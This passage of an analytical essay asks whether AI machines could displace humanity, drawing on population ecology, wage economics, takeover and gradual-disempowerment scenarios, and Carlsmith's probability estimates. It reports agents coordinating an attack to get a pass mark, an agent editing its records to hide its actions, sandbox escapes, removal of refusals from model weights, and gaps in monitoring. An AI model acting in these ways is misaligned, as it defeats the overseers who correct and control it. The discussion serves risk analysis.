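If each machine takes up 0.2 of a human place instead, 100 billion machines take up 20 billion places, but there are only 10 billion. The human population then falls to zero, though not necessarily quickly. If it could grow by 2% a year in an empty world, it would shrink by about 2% a year once few people were left, halving roughly every 35 years. Nobody would have to kill them, because deaths would exceed births.

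| Places each machine costs people | People (billions) | Machines (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.05 | 5.3 | 94.7 |
| 0.09 | 1.1 | 98.9 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 100 |

The dividing line is at 0.1, where a full population of machines would use exactly 10 billion human places. In the second row, machines outnumber people 18 to one and people still persist. But if the Earth could support only 20 billion machines and each used 0.6 of a human place, together they would use 12 billion places and people would die out. We can therefore learn very little about displacement from forecasts of robot numbers unless we also know how much each robot uses.

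Other values give other results. *Coevolution Based Adaptive Monte Carlo Localization (CEAMCL)*, which uses the equations in a method for helping robots work out where they are, lists four outcomes: the first population wins, the second wins, both persist, or the winner depends on which was larger at the start. The last outcome requires each population to harm the other more than it limits itself.

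### What the equations leave out

The equations assume that all interaction is harmful, but machines could raise the number of people the Earth can support, for example by improving farms or building cheap power plants. If they raised the human carrying capacity from 10 billion to 30 billion, then at the damaging rate of 0.2 places per machine, the populations would settle at 12.5 billion people and 87.5 billion machines. That is more people than there would be without machines. Present machines probably help more than they compete, since people build them to be useful.

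Machines could also harm people without using anything people need. Grey squirrels, introduced to Britain from North America, compete with native red squirrels for food, but they also carry a virus that kills the reds. Machines might similarly poison rivers or heat the air. An estimate of how much food or electricity machines use would not include this damage.

The basic equations also leave out strategy. *A New Lotka-Volterra Model of Competition With Strategic Aggression* (2020) adds deliberate attacks by one population. Both sides' losses rise with the attacker's numbers and aggressiveness, so the attacker must weigh its own losses against the extra room it would gain.

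In the equations, human population growth also depends on available resources, but people in rich countries have few children for reasons that have little to do with running out of food. People can also change the competition coefficients by making machines more efficient or refusing to connect them.

### What each side needs

| Resource | People's main uses | Machines' main uses | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
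| Energy | Food, heating, transport, electricity | Electricity | High for electricity |
| Land | Farms and pasture | Power plants, data centres, mines | Small now, but could grow |
| Water | Farming, drinking | Cooling, chipmaking | High in dry places |
| Minerals | Wiring, vehicles, fertiliser | Chips, motors, batteries | High for copper, low for chip-grade silicon |
| Food | Essential | None | None directly |

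Electricity is the clearest example of a resource that both machines and people need. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. It projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, or just under 3%. AI accounts for only part of this, because data centres also run email, video and ordinary business software.

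Data centres can use a large share of a local electricity supply even when they use a small share of the world's. They use more than a fifth of the metered electricity in Ireland, and in August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for large new users such as data centres. In this dispute, people were competing with other people, not with machines, for a scarce resource. Companies want the electricity, other customers don't want higher bills or blackouts, and officials have to choose between them. The pause is also evidence that people still control the relevant coefficient, since a data centre without a grid connection must find its own power or do without.

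Land is less of a problem for now. In a sunny place, a solar farm averages very roughly 10 watts per square metre of its site. At that rate, solar farms covering about 11,000 square kilometres could supply the electricity that the agency expects data centres to use in 2030. Farms and pasture cover about 48 million square kilometres, over 4,000 times as much.

Sustained growth could change this. Covering a tenth of the world's farmland with solar panels would produce about a thousand times as much electricity as data centres used in 2024. Data centres would need that much after their use doubled about ten times. The agency's projection implies a doubling every five years, so ten doublings would take half a century. In Binder's automated economy, where output nearly doubles every year, they could take little more than a decade. Machines could put panels in deserts or offshore before using farmland,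 but a population that kept doubling would eventually fill the deserts too.

An indirect overlap could hurt people most through food, because plants convert sunlight into useful energy inefficiently. The world has about 5,800 square metres of farmland and pasture per person. Solar panels on the same area would produce about 58 kilowatts on average, enough to run more than a hundred A100 processors at full power. Much pasture is too cold, cloudy or steep for solar panels to be practical. Still, if machines and people competed for the same sunny field, it could power far more processors than the number of people it could feed.

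### Comparative advantage and the ten-cent clerk

At first, people and machines would compete for resources mostly by bidding. A machine's owner who can outbid a farmer for a field doesn't need to seize it. People would have to earn enough to outbid the machines.

The old economic principle of comparative advantage seems to imply that they could. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of something else to do it than another producer would. Even someone who is worse than others at every task has a comparative advantage in something.

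Suppose an agent on a rented processor costs $2 an hour. In an hour it can write 100 reports or answer 20 letters, while a human clerk can write one report or answer one letter. In the time it takes to answer a letter, the agent could write five reports, but the clerk could write only one. The clerk therefore has a comparative advantage in letters, although the agent answers them 20 times as fast. Total output is greatest if the clerk answers only letters and the agent writes reports.

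But no employer will pay more than ten cents for a letter, because the agent would answer it for ten cents, so the clerk can earn at most ten cents an hour. That is five times the two cents an hour the clerk would earn writing reports, but it is still too little to buy lunch. The gains from trade are real, but the principle doesn't determine how large they are. Barnett (2025) makes the same point in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, arguing that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy enough calories.

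The optimist's best reply is that the agent may not stay cheap. If agents were in such demand that one cost $200 an hour, the clerk could earn up to $10. Computing power spent on letters can't be used to cure diseases, so if processors had more valuable uses, people would still write the letters. But a price of $200 would also encourage companies to make more processors, so the clerk's wage depends on demand for computing continuing to outgrow supply.

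*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith, points out that, historically, new tasks for people seem to have appeared faster than machines took over old ones. That is good evidence about machines that could do some tasks, but weaker evidence about a machine that could also do the new tasks as soon as they appeared. *On comparative advantage and AGI* uses the example of horses. No economic law guaranteed work for as many horses as there had been before the car, and people now keep far fewer, largely for entertainment.

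### Why land matters to wages

Korinek and Stiglitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, consider what happens when a machine can fully replace a worker. Each extra machine then affects wages as an extra worker would. In the short run, before anyone has built more factories for the extra labour to use, wages fall and factory owners gain what the existing workforce loses. If the number of factories can grow along with the number of machines, wages may recover completely, although they become a tiny share of a huge economy.

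Wages don't recover in this way when production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land. A standard formula, similar to one that Barnett uses, shows how much this matters:

output = technology × labour<sup>0.6</sup> × capital<sup>0.3</sup> × land<sup>0.1</sup>

Labour includes both people and machines, and capital means equipment and buildings. The exponents are illustrative, and each equals the share of income its input earns. Suppose labour and capital both double ten times, to 1,024 times their present amounts, while land and technology stay the same. Output rises to 512 times its present level. The wage is a fixed share of output divided by the amount of labour, so it falls by half. The rent on each field rises to 512 times its present level.

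Half the present wage would be bad but survivable in a rich country. The greater problem is land, which people need for food and housing. The amount of land that an hour's wage can rent has fallen by a factor of 1,024. If technology doubled over the same period, the wage would return to its old level, but rent would be 1,024 times what it was, so a worker could afford no more land than without the doubling.

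The formula may understate or overstate how easily land can be replaced. Vertical farms and synthetic food would weaken the effect. But if production requires a certain amount of land, the landowners' share would rise above a tenth and wages would fall further.

Barnett expects technology to keep wages up for some time after AGI arrives, because machines could also do research, but he doesn't think this can last forever. If productivity grew 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stops improving, more machines will mean lower wages. This is a strong argument that growth must end eventually, but we can't infer much about the next century from a limit somewhere in the next 30,000 years. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years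 and a two in three chance within 100, though he doesn't calculate these odds from the formula.

He also explains why wages might not stop falling when people can no longer live on them. In the past, wages fell to subsistence and roughly stayed there, because when they fell lower, fewer workers survived and the shortage raised wages again. If machines can do all the same work, wages can fall to the cost of running a machine. Similarly, ecologists hold that when several species compete for one scarce resource, the species that can survive on the lowest level of it should displace the rest. On this view, competition from a machine that needed only electricity would lower wages until people starved, unless they had another source of income.

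In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2023) describe labour as economically redundant when one more worker produces less value than it costs to keep that worker alive. There may still be jobs at that point, but they would pay too little to live on.

### Restrepo's more hopeful model

The economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a less gloomy conclusion about wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that computers can eventually do every kind of work, though some of it may take a great deal of computing, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

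Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, which probably includes producing energy and food, is essential to growth. Supplementary work, such as live performance or crafts, doesn't have to increase for output to keep growing. Restrepo proves that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, but it may leave some supplementary work to people because processors have more valuable uses. Fortune (2026) reported this as a claim that most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo only calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work may never be automated.

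A person's wage then depends on how much computing it would take to replace them:

wage = value of one unit of computing × units needed to do that person's work

People who do supplementary work that computers have not taken over earn less than this, since otherwise it would pay to automate them. Wages remain above zero, but they stop rising with the economy. Their share of total income is at most

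human computing ÷ (human computing + machine computing),

where human computing is the amount that would replace everybody's work. As machines multiply, this share approaches zero.

How soon that would happen is less clear than the limit itself. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and that the world's computers can perform 10<sup>21</sup>. By those figures, 8.3 billion brains do between 83,000 and 8.3 million times as much as all the computers. Computing power would have to double 16 to 23 times to match the brains, which would take 33 to 46 years at one doubling every two years. However, a computer may need much less computing power than a brain to replace a worker, just as pocket calculators replaced people who added up columns of figures.

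The path also matters to workers. Restrepo expects automation to be gradual if computing power is scarce, giving people time to move between tasks. If computing power is plentiful and all that is missing is a better program, that program may appear suddenly. When it takes over the last task that a group of workers could do, their wages drop at once.

Restrepo concludes that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AGI, they could produce what they did before and earn their old wages. In an efficient economy, this move can't increase total output, so they must already be producing at least that much outside the zone. A similar argument would have reassured the clerk, who could always leave the agents and work for other people.

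Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if production depends on other finite resources, because the zone would then have to bid for land and energy against the rest of the economy. This is the case that worries Barnett. Their disagreement over wages is therefore mostly about whether AGI would increase the supply of resources like land and energy fast enough to keep them from limiting production. Restrepo thinks it would help, and cheap solar power is some reason to agree, but it is harder to see how AGI would make more land near a city where people want to live.

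### Who owns the field

People with low wages aren't necessarily poor, because they may have other income. A retired landlord earns no wages and may live very well. In the example with ten doublings, the rent on a field rose 512-fold, so a worker who owned one would be far richer than today even after wages had halved. Restrepo adds that the combined income from labour, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that people own these resources. But rent goes to the landowner, so it wouldn't help a tenant who lives on wages.

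Governments could share out the gains from growth. If the economy grew 512 times, distributing 1% of its output equally would give everyone about five times today's average output per person, assuming the population stayed the same. Higher land prices would reduce what this income could buy, but people could still afford far more of most other goods. Korinek and Stiglitz favour taxes on land and similar resources, since landowners can't respond to a tax by producing less land. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and distributing the returns. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* finds that a planner who wanted to maximise total well-being would share the machines' income and phase out work, starting with people who produce little and dislike their jobs.

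Barnett is broadly optimistic about human welfare for similar reasons, but he warns that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution. People could therefore live comfortably even if his pessimism about wages is justified, but their comfort would depend on property and politics, which could become less secure once employers and governments no longer needed their work.

Korinek and Stiglitz also consider machines that nobody owns, which trade on their own account. At first people would benefit, partly because the machines would mostly buy things such as silicon that people have little use for. Later the machines would bid up the price of land and energy. Korinek and Stiglitz think the human population could then shrink without famine, if more and more couples decided that they couldn't afford the space and schooling for two children. As a defence, they suggest forbidding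 people to sell some of their land and energy rights to machines, which would create a kind of human "reservation". Without the ban, impatient owners might accept a high price and leave their children without an income.

Displacement through the market would be hard to recognise as an attack, because each sale would be voluntary and each machine might obey the law. People could still end up with less and less to live on. This could happen without any hatred of people, but only if machines or their owners kept what they earned while most people owned very little.

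### Fight, trade or ignore

Machines strong enough to take land by force might do so instead of buying it, depending on how much they would lose by fighting. Suppose they have a 95% chance of winning land worth 100 units and would lose 10 units in the war. They can expect to gain 85 units. If people have a 5% chance of keeping the land and would lose 4 units, they can expect to end up with 1. Any agreement that gave the machines between 85 and 99 units would be better for both sides than war. The machines therefore have a good reason to avoid war, but only because they can get most of the land without one.

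Such an agreement may still fail because people might not believe the machines would keep it, especially if the machines were doubling in number and could demand more later. People would then have a reason to attack while they still had a chance, and machines that expected this would have a reason to attack first. It would be much easier to reach an agreement with the kind of agent Bostrom describes, which makes keeping promises one of its final goals and lets others verify that goal.

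If machines were certain to win a war and needed almost no resources to do so, the threat of war would no longer protect people. Trade would protect them only if they were worth more to the machines alive and trading than the resources they used. The clerk who earns ten cents an hour makes 80 cents in an eight-hour day. Solar panels on the clerk's 5,800 square metres of land would produce about 1,400 kilowatt-hours a day, worth $70 at five cents each. Even if panels and upkeep cost 95% of this, the land would still be worth $3.50 a day to a machine that cared only about resources. By these rough figures, trade alone would not protect the clerk, though law, affection or shared ownership might.

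Trade also requires communication. Katja Grace has suggested that ants could do useful work for people in narrow spaces, and that people don't trade with them mainly because the two can't communicate. Machines trained on human writing would not have that problem. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading Restrepo's model as formalizing the hope that a superior party with limited time would still find it useful to trade with weaker ones. A much stronger party may also tolerate a weaker one for other reasons. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves scare off other predators, and the wolves leave the young monkeys alone because the herd helps them catch rodents.

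An optimist can add that open conflict is rare even where needs or interests clash. People could probably wipe out many kinds of jellyfish, but it is easier to swim somewhere else. They ignore most plankton. Perhaps very capable machines would treat people the same way. Greater ability would make people easier to avoid as well as easier to defeat.

These examples show that a stronger species often has no reason to fight, but they are a poor guide to how often machines would leave people alone. People ignore plankton because they don't want to build on the open sea. People have been just as indifferent to many rainforest animals, which lost their habitat when farmers wanted the land. Machines that ignored people would be harmless while they kept to deserts or the Moon, but they would harm people if they later needed farmland.

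## How people could lose control, and whether they could stop it

People who needed the farmland would presumably try to keep it. They could lose a direct struggle with the machines, or they could already have let machines make the decisions about land, money and law. Researchers usually call a seizure of power a "takeover" and a slow handover "gradual disempowerment."

### Taking power against resistance

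In the usual takeover story, as Estep (2026) summarises it in *Instrumental succession*, an AI plans in secret for a long time and then acts so fast that people have lost before they know it has begun. Whatever the details, machines that took power from people who resisted would need:

1. access to things that matter, such as networks, money or weapons;
2. coordination, so that many copies follow one plan;
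3. concealment, until it is too late for people to respond;
4. physical means, either robots or people who will do what the machines want.

Agents have already gained some access, coordinated with each other and concealed their actions on a small scale. Hundreds of them worked together to attack Hugging Face, and one in the British tests edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. People discovered both, but we can't tell how often concealment would succeed because we only know of cases in which it failed.

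A plot is harder to hide when more agents take part. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of giving the plot away. If 700 agents take part, as in the Hugging Face attack, the chance that none of them gives it away is 0.99<sup>700</sup>, or less than one in a thousand. This assumes that the chances are independent. But copies of one model might all evade the same monitor, in which case a large plot would be hardly more likely to be detected than a small one.

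Physical means of taking control are probably the furthest off, because the few thousand humanoid robots that companies have sold can't run a power grid. But human dictators rely on soldiers and officials to control a population, and a machine might also get people to work for it by paying, deceiving or threatening them.

Estep thinks the takeover story fits current language models poorly, because they have no final goal of their own. They take on the temporary goals of millions of users, and he writes that such an AI "contains goals as a river contains water". He attributes reports of models protecting themselves to imitation of human behaviour in their training text. He may be right, but a machine that imitated self-preservation well enough would be as hard to switch off as one with a real drive to survive. An agent also has a goal for as long as its task lasts, and the only goal of the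 agents that attacked Hugging Face was to get a pass mark. Estep acknowledges that a hostile takeover remains possible.

### Aguirre's invasive species

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks people could lose control simply by leaving AGI uncontained. His essay *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (AI Frontiers, 2025) begins with the case where a company publishes a model's weights or a thief steals them. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can use the same kind of training to remove the refusals. Removing them from Meta's Llama 2 cost about $200 in server fees.

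Aguirre expects an unrestricted AGI to acquire resources, protect itself and multiply, as cane toads and zebra mussels did when people brought them to places with few defences against them. If it also kept improving its own design, it would become a "successor species". He considers this virtually inevitable if AGI is widely released.

Removing a model's refusals makes it more obedient to whoever is using it, which is dangerous if the user is a terrorist but doesn't make the model independent. Aguirre's case for a machine that obeys nobody relies on the idea that power and self-improvement help with almost any goal, which supports much weaker predictions than he needs. The comparison with cane toads also leaves out the other AI systems that companies and governments would have by then. Aguirre replies that these would help defenders less than attackers, since rich countries already have excellent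 virologists and terrorists don't. This is a good reply about weapons, but it less clearly applies to hunting down a runaway program.

He concedes that people could in principle build AGI and remain dominant, though only through a deliberate international effort. His prediction is therefore about AGI that escapes or that somebody gives away.

He imagines a replacement that involves little violence. People debate whether an AI should be allowed to practise law or run a company while AIs are already doing both. By the time the public demands regulation, no human institution has the power to change course quickly.

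### Handing control over

In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, from Keep The Future Human, Aguirre describes how losing control might feel to the people in charge. A chief executive whose competitors take advice from AGI has to do the same or fall behind. The advice stays good, but the executive understands less and less of the reasoning behind it, and eventually only clicks "yes, go ahead". A military commander facing an automated enemy would have even less time to think.

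In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of where such decisions might lead. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems need people to function. They think this need matters more, though it is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on people.

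In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies grow coffee and ship it to cities because people there have money, and most of those people have money because somebody needs their work. If machines did the work, the money would by default go elsewhere, and companies would have less reason to supply what people want.

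A government depends on people for taxes, administration and force. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse to turn up or to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which gets its income from something like oil and so needs its citizens' cooperation less.

Suppose a government collects 80 units of tax from ordinary people and 20 from AI companies. If half the people stop paying in protest, it loses 40% of its revenue and will probably negotiate. If AI companies later pay 720 units while people still pay 80, the same protest costs the government only 5% of its revenue. The protest then puts much less pressure on the government, even though nobody has lost the vote or become poorer.

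Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its believers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology alive without human believers by writing about it, recommending it and repeating it to one another.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state corrected the economy, for instance by taxing AI and sharing out the money, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could also spend their growing profits on influencing politicians and public opinion. In a mild outcome, people might be well off but unable to direct much of what happens. At worst, they would be like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they don't understand, or they might be unable to afford food at all.

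Governments sometimes look after people they do not need economically. Retired people do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them generously because they vote. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil, and people still staff its courts, ministries and police. These cases suggest that votes and laws can protect people who are not economically useful, at least while other people enforce the laws. The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* is therefore strongest on automated police and armies, because a government that had them could ignore an election.

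People could lose control in this way even if no machine had free will or disliked them. An accounting program, a hiring program and a police drone could each do what their owners asked, and people could still lose influence over the system as a whole. The machines wouldn't have to resist anyone who objected, because their owners would keep them running for fear of losing business to a rival. The motive premise allows for this, but the pressure to keep the machines running would come mainly from competition between people.

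### Instrumental succession

Estep's own theory connects gradual disempowerment with instrumental convergence. He points out that AI companies already do for their machines what Bostrom expected machines to do for themselves. The companies guard the weights against theft, keep the systems running, make each version more capable, and buy chips and electricity. They do this for commercial reasons, whether or not the machines want anything.

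His "instrumental succession thesis" is that companies will delegate more and more of this work to the AI, until the system has its own tendency to protect and expand itself. He compares this to a car with two sets of controls. A human does all the driving at first, but the automatic driver learns from every manoeuvre and gradually takes over, until the human's steering wheel isn't connected to anything.

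Estep's main evidence is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the work, so the figure shows that they are quickly delegating labour rather than control. Estep worries that review will become a formality once the AI's work is too difficult for people to check.

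People may hand over control to AI soonest in security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon drive most of the company's security work, including its defences against other models. That may well be the best available defence, but it would put AI systems in charge of protecting AI systems, which is close to what Estep describes.

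Because he believes the succession is already under way, he wants people to merge with AI. He also suggests that the major AI systems might merge with one another so that they stop competing, but this would remove the independent systems that people might otherwise use against one that went wrong.

### What people could use to stop it

To judge the failure-of-defence premise, we need to know how people could stop machines today and what might weaken those means.

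| What people control | How they could use it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Disconnect a data centre | Data centres with their own power plants; hospitals and waterworks that rely on the same computers |
| Chip plants | Refuse to sell chips or spare parts | Other suppliers; chips already sold keep working |
| Maintenance | Stop repairing the machines | Robots that can do repairs; too few trained people |
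| Law | Ban a system or fine its owner | Companies that move abroad or lobby for weaker rules |
| Force | Occupy or destroy a site | Automated armies; sites in countries that would fight back |

Cutting the power and embargoing chips work at very different speeds. Cutting the power stops a data centre within minutes unless it has a backup supply, but it is of little use against copies whose location nobody knows. If processors last about five years, a complete chip embargo would mean that roughly a fifth of them wear out each year without being replaced. That would be too slow to stop a sudden takeover, but it would be effective against a machine population that was growing over decades.

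Dependence makes all of these means harder to use. If AI does 2% of a company's work, the staff could replace it by working about ten minutes longer each day. If it does 60%, the remaining staff would have to do two and a half times their current work. Kulveit and colleagues add that people will stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, so the skills needed to manage without AI could disappear before the jobs do. A government might then be afraid to shut AI down even if it still could.

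Competing companies and countries each have a reason to let someone else stop instead. Suppose two companies each gain 3 if both pause and 2 if neither does. If only one pauses, it gains nothing and its rival gains 5. Each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would gain more if they both paused than if neither did. A fine of 3 for carrying on would make pausing the better choice for each.

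Nobody can enforce fines between countries. Keep The Future Human lists four ways a race between them could end: they could agree to stop or have a halt forced on them, one could win and stop the others, they could destroy one another's ability to continue, or several could reach superintelligence at about the same time. Aguirre fears that a government that saw a rival about to win would sabotage the rival's chip plants or training runs, which could lead to a major war. That risk makes force a poor way to stop AI in another country, even when it would work.

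People also have to notice that something is wrong. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent that copied itself as fast as Palisade's did might make one or two copies in that time. OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so a less careful rival could save computing power by skipping it.

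Gradual disempowerment might never produce a clear warning. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes it as a risk with no single agent behind it and no defining event. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want governments to track measures such as AI's share of the economy, how many major company decisions AI systems make, and how much money they spend without supervision. Even if these measures rose, people would still have to argue about what level was too high.

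### The pauses of 2026

Two leading AI companies slowed their own work in 2026, which is the best recent evidence that people can stop when they choose to. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped running its research models anywhere they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. OpenAI admitted that the new security measures had caused great cost and delay. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman said the whole industry should agree on safety standards, but the company acted alone for the time being.

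OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of agents attack its defences. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents broke out of their restricted environments and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

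Outside evaluators were less able to confirm that the repairs had worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

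Anthropic's delay is better evidence of foresight, because no incident forced it. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, the company said it had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models and would wait 14 days before using any newly trained model for AI research. Dozens of engineers moved from making models more capable to making them safer. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if its security was not good enough by January.

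These decisions disprove the strongest claim about rivalry, that no company can slow down unless the others do. They are weaker evidence that people could stop AI they already depended on, because the companies mostly delayed future models and their customers could keep using the existing ones. Each company also decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doesn't think the industry could or should do much more than slow down. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him as calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but that promise depends on the company's own judgement, and nobody else can hold it to that.

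Most of the commitments in force are voluntary too. Anthropic and several other companies have signed an agreement with President Trump to police themselves. Amodei argues only legislation would make every company comply. He wants compulsory testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, and a ban on training or deploying models above certain levels of ability unless safety has improved to match. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people. A company that ignored these proposals would have faced no fine.

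### Whether people would go along with it

Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument think it portrays people as far too passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios every reaction makes matters worse and hardly anybody organises to resist. People have often organised when machines threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI and won limits on how studios could use it. Jedlička thinks skilled professionals who lose work to AI may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

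Jedlička also expects countries to differ. The European Union has strong labour protections and stricter AI laws, China's government controls its companies closely, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Early decisions can last a long time, like the standard railway width Britain chose in 1846. He borrows a historian's comparison of a new technology to an open door, which people can still choose whether to walk through.

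Kulveit and colleagues say that those who refuse to delegate to machines will lose out to those who don't. This is often true of companies but less true of institutions without direct competitors, which is a good reason not to treat the handover as automatic. A court that insists on human judges doesn't lose its cases to a faster court, and a parliament can require human judges in every court in the country. Countries do compete, however, and the pressure to automate an army would be much harder to resist than the pressure to automate a court.

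The historical examples are less encouraging than Jedlička's general point. The machine-breakers lost, and he accepts that their direct effect was often short-lived. The Hollywood writers did better because the studios still needed their scripts. A strike works by withholding labour that somebody needs, so people who wait until machines can do every job will no longer be able to strike effectively.

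Resistance might not be peaceful. Jedlička imagines one political bloc whose jobs and profits depend on AI, and another of people who have lost work or independence because of it. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI arrives. Such a conflict might stop the machines, but each side could also decide that it needs better machines to defeat the other.

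## How likely the premises are when taken together

Failure of defence is the last of the five premises. Someone could find all five plausible and still think displacement unlikely, because the argument needs every one of them. If each has an 80% chance of being true, assuming that the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is

0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 33%.

At 60% each, it is about 8%. The best-known calculation of this kind concerns a closely related argument.

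### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems would seize power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He uses that term loosely for an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion: 65%.
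2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage: 65%.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40%.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

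Multiplying these gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

Four of the six premises are more likely than not, yet the conclusion has only about a one in twenty chance.

These premises cover capability, motive and failure of defence. They leave out reproduction and competition, because a machine could take power while people still ran the mines and power plants. A full estimate for displacement would have to include both, which could only lower the figure. Carlsmith's last premise is a judgement about how bad the outcome would be. Anyone who only wants to know whether people would lose control can leave it out, which barely changes his answer.

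Changing one or two of the other premises can matter much more.

| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Premise 1 raised to 95% | 7.5% |
| Premises 1 and 2 both raised to 95% | 8.9% |
| Premise 5 raised to 80% | 10.3% |
| Premises 3 and 5 both raised to 80% | 20.6% |
| Premises 3 and 5 both lowered to 10% | 0.3% |

Someone impressed by AI's progress since 2021 might well give the first premise a higher probability, but even certainty about it would multiply the overall probability by only about one and a half. The probabilities of the third and fifth premises have more room to rise. Two people could therefore estimate the risk at 20% and at well under 1% solely because they disagree about how hard it is to make machines safe and whether people could contain a failure.

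Carlsmith ran a similar test with low and high probabilities for each premise and got answers from about 1% to about 40%. He says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worries that most people he discusses AI with are already concerned about it, and that very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his 5% estimate to over 10%, without saying which premises had changed. Small changes would have been enough, since raising the first five premises to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% doubles the combined probability. More recently, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future in "double-digit" percentages, with no deadline. He was about to join Anthropic, although he thought neither it nor any other developer had an adequate plan for building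 superintelligence safely. Working out the most promising plan he could find had made him more pessimistic.

### Premises that stand or fall together

Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives the wrong answer if the premises depend on one another and the probabilities don't account for this. A machine that was much better than people at strategy would probably also be better at hiding its plans and designing factories, so evidence for one premise may be evidence for others.

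Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI progress will be very fast. If it is, each of the five premises for displacement has a 90% chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Each premise then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying those figures gives 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 3%. The correct calculation treats the two cases separately:

0.5 × 0.9<sup>5</sup> + 0.5 × 0.1<sup>5</sup> ≈ 30%.

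Carlsmith estimates the probability of each premise assuming that the earlier ones are true, so in principle his figures allow for this. But as he admits, it is hard to imagine how much one's views would change after learning that several alarming things had happened.

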